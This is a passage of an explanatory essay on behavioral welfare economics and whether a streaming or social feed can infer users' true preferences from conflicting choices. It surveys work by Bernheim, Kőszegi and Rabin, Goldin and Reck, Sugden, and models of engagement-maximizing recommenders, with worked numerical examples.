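A criterion that doesn't rank the article against the clip may seem to leave unanswered the only question that matters for the app. The problem gets worse as the analyst counts more choice situations. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if the analyst counted every conceivable one, conflicts might be so common that choices would be "essentially useless" as a guide.

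They give an example based loosely on an experiment with jam. A shopper takes strawberry when offered it with any one other flavor, but takes nothing when offered thirty. Under P*, strawberry may be best for the shopper, who picks it whenever the decision is manageable, but taking nothing may also be best, since the shopper chose that from the full shelf. An analyst faces the same ambiguity when a user opens a streaming service, sees hundreds of titles and closes it.

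Bernheim replies that the ambiguity reflects the limits of what anyone knows, and that it is sometimes small in practice. In a study of pension defaults, he and his colleagues found that employees behaved as if changing their contribution were extremely costly. Theories differ on whether that cost is real, but the best default barely depended on which frames the analyst counted, because only people who change their contribution incur the cost, and for most of them it is low.

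Feeds may be a harder case. A user's choices in the queue and in the feed conflict over how she spends her evening, which is most of what is at stake, and this conflict affects everyone who uses the feed. A partial ranking still has some use. The app can remove the spam without deciding between the article and the clip, and a scoring formula that puts spam first because it attracts accidental taps is wrong on either domain.

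### Whose values select the domain?

*Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* argues that nobody can call a choice flawed without some standard of correctness, and this applies to any attempt to exclude choices. An analyst who drops the autoplay column because feeds seem a waste of time is using a standard that the user may not share, yet the resulting ranking will look like the user's own.

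There is evidence that people rely on their own preferences when choosing for others, even when they have good information about what those others want. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could decide for others. When the researchers told participants what the other person preferred, they used that information to choose which option to impose, but they relied on their own preference to a similar extent. Similarly, an engineer who reads long articles may well conclude that users reveal their real preferences when they set queues.

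Bernheim argues that analysts must state and justify every exclusion, so that others can reject it, and that they can repeat the analysis for several domains. For the app, they would report that the article ranks first if choices from the feed are excluded, that the clip ranks first if choices from the queue are excluded, and that the two are unranked if both sets of choices are included. Someone who disagrees with one of these results can then see which assumption to dispute.

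This test still depends on the analyst's values, but it makes them visible. Discounting choices that rest on misunderstanding, but not those that rest on impulse, is itself a judgment about which influences matter. The analyst must also decide how much someone has to understand. A user may know that a feed will keep her up late without having a vivid sense of how the next day will feel. Whether she counts as informed depends on whether the analyst requires that vivid sense. Still, an analyst who must find a false belief has much less freedom than one who may discount any choice that looks unwise.

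### Can informed choices be bad for the chooser?

Many welfare economists hold that only the interests of other people can justify overriding what someone wants for herself. Thoma (2020) describes this as an ideal of deference to a person's own view of what is good for her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees more room for paternalism. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) argues that people sometimes choose against their own interest even when the stakes are high, and that this casts doubt on John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others.

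Bernheim could agree if the bad choices come from misunderstanding. Sunstein's case also rests on human error. He mostly favors nudges, such as warnings and default rules, which leave the decision to the individual and are meant to help people do better by their own standards.

A more demanding objection is that a person's ends can themselves be bad for her. A user might know that she will lose her job and her closest friendships if she keeps scrolling until three every morning, and scroll anyway because she values the feed more. Her choice passes Bernheim's test, but anyone who thinks that friendship is good for people however little they value it can say that she is harming herself.

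Bernheim replies that an analyst who weighs the parts of a user's life differently than she does is only disagreeing with her, and has no objective basis for claiming the better view. This is persuasive when the choice is between an article and a clip. It is less persuasive when a user loses everything else she cares about, since most people would think something had gone wrong in her life without first asking whether she had misunderstood the feed. But such cases do little to justify routinely regulating ordinary use. Officials make errors too, lobbyists influence them, and a limit that helps one user may deprive another of her main contact with friends.

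People can also end up worse off when everyone is informed and nobody's goals are mistaken. UBS Center's *Why we choose what we do not want* (2026) describes Sunstein's idea of a "product trap", a product that people use because it exists, although they would collectively prefer a world without it. Many young users put TikTok and Instagram in this category. Each user may be choosing correctly given that the others use the app, like the two friends who stay on messaging app B. Like standard economics, Bernheim and Rangel accept that a policy can improve on everyone's choices when a market fails.

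### The charge of hidden paternalism

Critics of regulation suspect that people who call others' choices mistakes simply disapprove of them. In 2026, *The Hidden Premise*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research center, accused critics of platforms of "smuggling paternalism through the back door". It criticizes an essay in *The Economist* by Marie Potel-Saville, a former competition lawyer, who argues that infinite scroll and similar features exploit people's minds and that platforms should have to prove that their designs are not predatory before releasing them. ICLE accepts that such critics often start from a real phenomenon, but argues that they relabel it as a market failure and demand far more intervention than the evidence supports.

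ICLE has financial ties to the industry it is defending. ICLE's *About Us* lists "industry partners" among its supporters, though it also states that ICLE accepts no government grants and does no contract research. ICLE doesn't disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch found tax filings that show it received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. In 2022, it received $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. These ties are a reason to check ICLE's factual claims, but they don't refute its argument.

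The argument is right about critics who infer from four hours of daily scrolling that users must be making a mistake. These critics have assumed the conclusion, and Bernheim's framework would reject the inference for the same reason. The argument has much less force against critics who show that users expected to stay ten minutes, stayed an hour, and would have acted differently if they had known, because such critics are appealing to the users' own judgment.

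ICLE's position also depends on a choice of domain. Its companion piece on competition policy, *The Nanny State Goes Shopping*, objects that regulators replace the public's "revealed preferences" with their own vision of the public interest. But the user who queues the article on Monday has also revealed a preference. A company that ranks the clip first because she watches it in the feed on Tuesday has excluded Monday's choice from the domain, and it has as much need to justify that as a regulator who excludes Tuesday's choice.

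Regulators can be open about their paternalism. *Optimal Paternalistic Regulation of Markets* (Combe and Le Yaouanq, 2026) models a planner who disagrees with buyers and sellers about what a good is worth to them. If the planner thinks that everyone overvalues the good but that the keenest buyers still benefit most, a tax works best. If the planner takes keenness itself as a sign of bias, limits on quantity or even a ban can be better. To regulate a feed this way, the planner would have to say whether the heaviest users gain the most from it or whether their behavior is the least reliable guide to what is good for them.

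## Can true preferences be recovered from mistaken choices?

If the user understood her options both when she set the queue and when she watched the feed, P* leaves the article and the clip unranked. Many behavioral economists want to rank them. They assume that she prefers one, that some psychological mechanism distorted at least one of her choices, and that an analyst who understands the mechanism can undo the distortion. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call this approach behavioral revealed preference. The analyst must infer both her preferences and her mistakes from the same choices.

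Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, defend the approach, but they start by arguing that choices never reveal welfare without some further assumption. Their example is deliberately absurd. A person always picks cake over a painful death. She could still be best off if someone imposed the death on her, provided that her welfare depends on the menu as well as on the outcome:

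welfare of death when nothing else is available > welfare of cake when both are available > welfare of death when both are available

Offering her a choice between menus doesn't help, because cake is available as long as she can pick the menu that includes it. We reject this account of her welfare on common sense grounds, but no choice she makes could refute it.

A more realistic example is a person who always shares a prize when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had given her the option. Similarly, someone who answers every message on an app would send the same replies whether she loves the conversation or wishes that people couldn't message her.

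An analyst who infers preferences from choices has to assume something about how people make mistakes, even if the assumption is that they never make any.

### Finding the preference behind a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin show that a modest assumption lets us infer much about people's true preferences from their mistaken choices. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads three times. A woman can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The first is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50, but she takes the second. After three tails, she instead favors bets that pay more on heads, even when they are worth less on average. When she has seen no flips, she takes the bets that are worth more on average.

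Suppose a woman accepts a smaller prize in order to bet on tails after a run of heads. If she likes money and doesn't care how coins land, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. An analyst who has identified this mistake can then make sense of her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she turns down a bet that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She would seem to want less fruit if the analyst didn't know that she expects tails. Given that belief, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case she thinks more likely. She therefore prefers oranges to apples, even though with a fair coin the bet she turned down gave her the same chance of getting five oranges instead of four.

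Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a general method for recovering preferences from mistaken choices. The analyst assumes just enough about preferences to infer people's beliefs from their bets, then compares those beliefs with the facts. If they differ, the analyst looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behavior in other settings.

The method can also detect people's mistakes about their own behavior. An app could ask a user to predict whether she will stop scrolling within twenty minutes, and pay her a few cents if she is right. If she always bets that she will stop and never does, she is wrong about her own behavior. The payment must be too small to affect whether she stops. Even then, if she only sometimes stops, she may bet on stopping to motivate herself, so losing the bet wouldn't prove that she had misjudged her behavior.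 Kőszegi and Rabin admit that they found no solution to this problem.

A harder problem is that an analyst can be sure someone made a mistake without knowing which choice was mistaken. In one example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anesthetic, and would choose that now, but asks for one during labor. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or perhaps she knew what she wanted but lacked the self-control to carry it through, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

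There is evidence that people misjudge states they are not in. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a dose of a substitute drug to be received at a set future time. Those craving the drug when they answered offered more than those who weren't, although the future occasion was the same. This gives some support for trusting Tuesday's choice over Monday's.

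### Preferences and their opposites

Machine learning researchers have faced the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns behavior that earns high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique used in the study of YouTube comments, infers the reward function from behavior. This is useful when an objective is easier to demonstrate than to write down, as with driving a car.

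Most methods assume that the person whose behavior they observe is rational apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behavior and so contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only what the two produce together. Here are three people who all choose the article:

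| Reward for the article | Reward for the clip | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| −2 | −1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the article whatever the rewards |

The same choices could come from a person who picks what is best for her, a person who picks what is worst for her, or a person with nothing at stake. However biased the behavior is, if it fits one combination of a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how she turns wants into choices), it also fits the combination with both reversed, because the two reversals cancel out. More data wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

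When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposites.

The simplest explanations are also bad ones. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to account for why mentioning an arbitrary number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposites for any reasonable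 programming language, but they argue without proof that realistic explanations need longer programs. A company that counts every minute of engagement as a minute well spent is in effect using the explanation on which nobody makes mistakes, and the simplicity of that explanation is no evidence that it is true.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People constantly judge that others are making mistakes, and often agree about it, so they must share some of these assumptions.

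### Two readings of the same impatience

Nobody seriously believes that people pursue what is worst for them, but reasonable theories can disagree in the same way. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows this with a standard formula for impatience, in which people give full weight to the present and a reduced weight to everything later.

Suppose the clip is worth 3 to the user on Tuesday evening. The article is worth nothing that evening but 4 on Wednesday, when it lets her join a conversation at work. When she decides, she gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of one half. On Monday the clip counts for 1.5 and the article for 2, so she queues the article. On Tuesday the clip counts for 3 and the article still for 2, so she watches the clip. The formula reproduces her reversal exactly, but it has at least two readings:

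- She really cares about all days equally, and an irrational pull toward the present makes her exaggerate today. The article is better for her, by 4 to 3.
- She really cares half as much about each day as about the day before it, and irrational anxiety makes her exaggerate the more distant days. Seen from Tuesday, the clip is better for her, by 3 to 2. It is also better seen from Monday, by 1.5 to 1.

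Bernheim lists three more readings, including a bargain between a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" who cares only about the present. All five predict the same choices, so the formula's success in predicting behavior is no reason to favor one reading over another. He thinks evidence from psychology and neuroscience can identify what motivates people, but not which of those motives economists should call preferences.

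Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful. They think economists can look for further behavior that distinguishes theories of mistakes, as they do with other theories. An obvious candidate is whether people want self-control devices. People who know they are too easily tempted have a reason to want them. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, describes a theory by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people neglect the future because they can picture it only dimly. Such people have no reason to restrict their later choices, since they will see their options more clearly when the time comes.

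A user's request for a lock on her feed is some evidence that temptation is the problem. The analyst learns less if she doesn't ask, because the user may see no need for a lock, wrongly expect to resist, or find it humiliating to admit that she can't.

### Counting the people who don't switch

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) look for the people whose choices don't depend on the frame. This approach doesn't commit them to one theory of why people make mistakes.

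Suppose an app randomly gives half its users the queue and the other half the autoplay feed, and offers everyone the article and the clip. In the queue 80 percent choose the article, and in the feed 40 percent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option a user prefers.
- The users in the two frames are alike, which random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would make the same choice in both frames prefers what they choose.
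- The frame pushes everyone the same way, so nobody would choose the article in the feed but the clip in the queue.

The 40 percent who choose the article in the feed would then also choose it in the queue. The 20 percent who choose the clip in the queue would also choose it in the feed. The remaining 40 percent switch. Among the users who choose consistently, the share who prefer the article is

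0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 2/3

Getting this answer for the app doesn't require observing anyone in both frames or identifying which individuals switch. That makes the method much easier to apply than P*, which requires knowing what the same person would choose in different frames.

For a platform, the most doubtful assumption is that consistent choosers get what they prefer. If the clip has a misleading thumbnail in both the queue and the feed, some of the 20 percent who always choose it would rather have the article. Goldin and Reck accept that their method can't detect a mistake that people make in every frame.

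The assumption that the frame pushes everyone the same way matters less here. Suppose 10 percent of users go against the frame, choosing the article in the feed and the clip in the queue. To produce the same totals, 30 percent must always choose the article, 10 percent must always choose the clip, and 50 percent must follow the frame. Three quarters of the consistent users then prefer the article. When the method finds a majority, it underestimates that majority if this assumption is violated.

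### What do the switchers want?

The calculation doesn't measure the preferences of the 40 percent who switch. The share of all users who prefer the article could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of the switchers prefer it, to 80 percent, if all of them do, so it isn't yet clear which option most users prefer.

If users who switch between frames have the same tastes as those who choose consistently, 67 percent of all users prefer the article. But the two groups may differ. Suppose half the users are commuters, of whom 80 percent choose the article in the queue and 20 percent in the feed. The other half watch at home, and their figures are 80 and 60 percent. Half of the consistent commuters prefer the article, compared with three quarters of the consistent home viewers. Most switchers are commuters. If switchers have the same tastes as consistent users of their own type, about 56 percent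 of switchers and 62.5 percent of all users prefer the article.

The app could also make the frame easier to resist, for example by adding a large button for changing what plays next. Suppose the share choosing the article then becomes 75 percent in the queue and 45 percent in the feed. Now 45 percent always choose the article, 25 percent always choose the clip and 30 percent switch. If the button didn't change anyone's tastes, half of the 10 percent who stopped switching prefer the article, but the preferences of the 30 percent who still switch remain unknown.

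Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that changed the default for its pension plan. When employees had to opt in, 49.1 percent enrolled, and when they had to opt out, 85.9 percent did. About 63 percent of employees were therefore consistent, and 78 percent of those preferred to enroll. The conclusion about all employees depends on what one assumes about the others:

| Assumption about switchers | Switchers who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
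|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| They resemble consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They keep the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

The second row is probably wrong, because groups with more consistent employees were also keener to enroll. But the estimates all indicate that most employees want the pension, so the firm can be fairly confident of that. The result for the app is less certain, because the possible answers run from 40 to 80 percent and a different assumption could reverse it.

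Some people would say that the switchers have no preference at all, and that the analysis should stop with the consistent users.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Hausman called the attempt to remove mistakes from people's choices and recover what they would otherwise have preferred "preference purification". In the best-known objection to it, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has coherent preferences, but forgetfulness, misjudgment and weak self-control in the shell interfere with acting on them.

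Infante and colleagues find it odd that behavioral economists in particular think like this. Psychology was supposed to explain how people decide, but purification uses it to explain only the errors, and nobody explains how the inner agent comes to have its preferences. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pointing out in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

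Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. To find out which he truly prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, because there may be no correct way to weigh health against pleasure. If there isn't, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then leave the effect of the display unchanged.

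A feed resembles that counter, because an analyst might correct every false belief a user has about two videos and find that she still plays whichever is on top.

One response identifies the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind and the shell with the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that there is no psychological evidence that the reflective part has a complete set of preferences of its own. Kahneman describes the reflective part as something the automatic part calls on when it runs into difficulty.

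This is a strong argument against assuming that a true preference always exists, though it doesn't show that one never does. Someone who would choose the article in the queue, in the feed and with a friend looking over her shoulder probably prefers it. The argument is strongest for switchers, whose choices change with the setting, and analysts need purification mainly for them.

### Valuing opportunities instead

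Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, has proposed an alternative that doesn't require coherent preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might turn out to want, so a larger set of options is better than a smaller one contained in it. If the user wants the article on Monday and the clip on Tuesday, she should be able to get each when she wants it, without anyone having to decide which she truly preferred.

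In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of the book in which Sugden develops this view, Collins calls the book an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. A contractarian recommends arrangements that each person could accept as to their own advantage, instead of telling a benevolent planner how to increase people's welfare. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a similar division across the whole field. Some economists infer welfare from behavior by assuming that what is good for people doesn't depend on context, and others by insisting on consumer sovereignty.

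Sugden uses the criterion to defend markets, in which sellers gain by offering people things they are willing to pay for. It is harder to apply to a feed, because a video that a user will never come across is not a real opportunity. Read literally, the criterion implies that a platform greatly increases its users' opportunities by adding a million videos, and that ranking the videos takes none away, since anyone can search for the low-ranked ones. The criterion is more plausible if it counts only the options that people can find with reasonable effort, in which case the algorithm largely determines what opportunities they have.

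In practice, a good search function, a switch to turn off autoplay and a choice between several ranking rules all give users access to things they might want. A company could offer these features without any theory of what its users truly prefer.

The opportunity criterion gives software no basis for ranking items that are equally easy to reach. If an article and a video clip are both one tap away, the user has the same opportunities whichever comes first, although the order may determine which one she opens. It is also unclear how the criterion applies to self-control devices. Being able to lock her feed gives the user an extra option on Monday, but if she uses it, she can't open the feed on Tuesday.

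More options can also make people worse off. In an example that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, someone eats candy when both candy and an apple are available, but would be happier with only the apple, because resisting candy is unpleasant. She might never ask anyone to take the candy away, since asking would mean admitting that she is weak. Sugden can reply that he is measuring opportunity, not welfare. That position is consistent, but it means a platform can't use his criterion to determine whether its users are better off.

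### Which mistakes can an analyst correct?

Defenders of purification can point out that someone has to decide how options are presented. A cafeteria manager who refuses to consider what is good for customers must still put either the cake or the fruit at the front, and a company must still choose weights for its ranking formula. Kőszegi and Rabin add that economists who decline to study mistakes are not being modest, because they still give advice based on the equally unobservable assumption that people don't make any.

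That is a good reason to want a standard, but it doesn't show that true preferences can provide one. If Joe has no preference between cake and fruit, a manager who puts the fruit in front for Joe's health should say so, and not claim to be carrying out Joe's hidden wishes.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers the charge about the inner agent more directly. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether the person's attitudes fit together. An analyst can ask what a more coherent version of someone's preferences would look like without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside her already holds them. But if several coherent versions are equally close to what she now wants, the analyst still has to pick one.

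People could perhaps decide for themselves which of their conflicting choices to keep. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked laboratory participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, participants could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. Many people therefore want the coherence that economists ask of them, at least when choosing between lotteries. A platform could similarly show a user that her queue conflicts with her viewing and ask which she would like to change. Her answer would still be a choice made in a particular frame, but she would make it knowing about the conflict.

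Purification is easiest to defend when people are simply misinformed. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people who buy gas or electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, because the product is identical and everyone would rather pay less. The same is true of a subscriber who accidentally pays for a streaming service twice. In both cases, we can tell what the person wants without assuming an inner agent.

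Light bulbs are a slightly harder case. Woodford describes an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky offered American consumers traditional bulbs and more efficient fluorescent ones at various prices, and drew some people's attention to the electricity cost of each. Those people were willing to pay substantially more for the efficient bulbs. If their choices show what consumers want when they know the facts, a modest subsidy for efficient bulbs makes consumers better off, but a ban on traditional bulbs makes them worse off, because some well-informed buyers still want them. As with the price labels that included sales tax, the information may also have changed how buyers felt, for instance by making them think they ought to buy the efficient bulb.

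## How can a platform that wants to help its users harm them by maximizing engagement?

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants only to make its users better off. It has no interest in keeping people longer to earn more from ads, the motive that critics of engagement-based feeds often blame. But the platform can observe only what users do, so it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users and chooses content to lengthen them. In the model, this can lead to long sessions that do users no good at all.

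### Two decision-makers in one user

A user sees a stream of posts or videos, one at a time. Two systems in her mind determine whether she continues to the next one. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 looks ahead and compares the visit with other uses of her time. If an item appeals to system 1, she continues even if system 2 would have chosen to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. It also decides whether she opens the app.

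Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the content's moreishness, the probability that an item makes system 1 go on to the next one.

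During the first part of a session, the user's system 2 wants to be on the platform. After each item, it has a probability of 1 − q of being done, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Each item in this part brings the user a net gain of v − W.

After that, system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts gives

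expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and she stays away, so her utility and her session length are both zero. Suppose W is 1 and v is 2:

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
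| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds produce the same average session of ten items, but one is the best in the table for her and the other is the worst. A company that sees only the length of her sessions can't tell which one it has built.

Now suppose the company can change only the moreishness of its content. Each time it raises p a little, sessions get longer, so every experiment looks like a success until p passes 5/6. Then she quits, and her sessions drop from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as a visit is worth something to her, the company can lengthen it by raising p slightly, so engagement peaks only when the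 visit is worth nothing. This would explain why some of the heaviest users of a service suddenly delete their accounts.

Zero utility means that she is no better off than if the app didn't exist. When users differ, only those on the point of leaving gain nothing. Suppose a second user has less to do elsewhere, so his W is 0.5. At p = 5/6 he still gains 5 from a visit, and he won't quit until p exceeds 15/16. If the company raises p to 15/16, the first user leaves and his sessions grow from 10 items to 20. Total engagement is unchanged, but the average session among people who still visit has doubled. A company that tracked only that average would think it had greatly improved the app, even though one user had left and the other now gained nothing.

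### When engagement is a good guide

Whether maximizing engagement harms users depends on the kind of content the platform can choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who sees guests emptying a bowl. The host can safely refill the bowl if it held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guests may be hoping the host will put it somewhere else, even as they reach for more.

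Changes that make content more moreish may also make it more valuable. Suppose the average value of an item is 2 + 0.8p, with W and q still at 1 and 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, her utility rises from 5 to 6 and her sessions lengthen from five items to six, so engagement is a good guide to her utility. Beyond that point, her utility falls because what she gives up by staying longer outweighs the items' higher value. Her sessions keep getting longer, reaching about 13.6 items when p is about 0.9, where her utility is zero. The company would have been right to conclude from its early experiments that longer sessions were better for her, but it could not have seen from later data on session length that this had stopped being true.

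Engagement can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. One feed offers short, clear videos with a value of 3 each, and she needs two on average. Another offers a long series with a value of 1.2 each, and she needs ten. With W at 1, the first feed is worth 4 to her and the second is worth 2, but the second gets five times the engagement. She watches every video deliberately, and watches more on the second feed only because it takes longer to give her what she came for.

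Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement can lead to the wrong content in only these two ways. The content that maximizes engagement must either be more moreish than the content that is best for the user, or hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item. Engagement is therefore a good guide if nothing the company can offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user produces sessions of ten items. That feed is worth about 10 to her, and their theorem implies that maximizing engagement instead would reduce that value by at most about 1.1.

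This result is hard to apply because a company can't observe p, q or v directly, but design changes offer some clues. Autoplay makes it less likely that system 2 regains control, so it should lengthen sessions most where content is moreish. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A reminder to take a break has the opposite effect, so users who still want more will carry on, while those whom system 1 was keeping there will leave. But a company can draw these conclusions only if it is right about how each feature affects people, and it can't learn that from the data alone.

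Showing more recommendations on the screen makes it more likely that system 2 will find something good, but also that something will catch system 1's attention first. If each recommendation has a 10 percent chance of catching system 1's attention, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five recommendations and 65 percent with ten. A company that chooses the number that maximizes engagement will therefore tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it shows too few.

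### Recommending what people will actually choose

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain why recommending the items that are best for users can fail, even when a company knows which items those are. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

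In the model, each item has an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest score, which is a weighted average of the two, and they can always choose something outside the platform. In an example with invented numbers, enrichment has a weight of one quarter and temptation three quarters. One user's alternative to the platform is online gambling, with an enrichment of 0 and a score of 6. Another's is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 12 and a score of 5.25.

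| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Score | What the gambler gets | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 (gambles) | 12 (studies) |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 1 | 1 |

The lecture is the most enriching video, but recommending it to the gambler does no good because he will ignore it. He is better off with the science show, which is tempting enough to keep him from gambling. The student should get the lecture because she will ignore it and go back to studying. Adding the cat video to either user's recommendations would leave that user worse off, since both would pick it.

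Anwar and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the enrichment of what people end up doing, on or off the platform, instead of the enrichment of what the platform recommends. They prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest value of

(chance she takes it × its enrichment) + (chance she doesn't × average enrichment of her alternatives)

The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the user's tastes and alternatives except which alternative she has at the moment. In practice it would have to estimate her tastes and alternatives from her choices and ratings, and ask her about her life off the platform.

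Tests of the method used simulated users and MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. In the simulations, recommending by clicks served users better than recommending by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because items that drew clicks kept users away from something worse. Maximizing engagement can thus be a reasonable policy for a service whose rivals are worse for people.

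The MovieLens test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The dataset records which films people rated, but not which films a service recommended to them or which they passed over. Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the recommendations, and they counted films outside their sample as the alternatives. They also assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, so a viewer never gives a film an extra star because it was hard to turn off. They then estimated each film's temptation, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of choices. Their method beat recommendations based on ratings and on clicks, but they had already proved that it is optimal if their model is correct. No real viewers received its recommendations, so the test can't show whether they would be better off.

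### What it costs users to correct the algorithm

Users could perhaps solve the problem themselves by ignoring content they don't want more of, as some listeners did in Cen and colleagues' music experiment. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement and infers the user's type from which recommendations she accepts or refuses.

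Suppose a woman listens to music while she works. Calm music is worth 10 to her each time. Songs by her favorite singer are worth only 8 because they distract her, but she listens to them for twice as long. The service plays the singer by default because so many other listeners want that. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the service learns from it, she gets nothing the first time and 10 every time after that. After five rounds she has 40 either way, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five rounds ahead. In general, she must look further ahead than

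value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Shirali gets the same threshold when people discount later rewards gradually instead of ignoring them after a fixed number of rounds. If the singer's songs were worth 9 to the listener, the threshold would rise from five rounds to ten. Correcting the algorithm therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though she also has less to gain. A listener whose patience falls below the threshold accepts the singer every time, and the service never learns that she would rather have calm music.

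A button for showing disinterest can help, even if using it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. She can then accept the singer just under half the time and press the button whenever the service offers those songs. In the first round she gets about 4 from the music, minus 1 for pressing the button, and from then on she gets calm music worth 10. She comes out ahead after 3.5 rounds instead of five. When she accepts the singer, she listens for twice as long as she does to calm music, but she accepts less than half the time, so the service gets more listening by playing calm music. It therefore has a reason to switch even if it doesn't care about her welfare.

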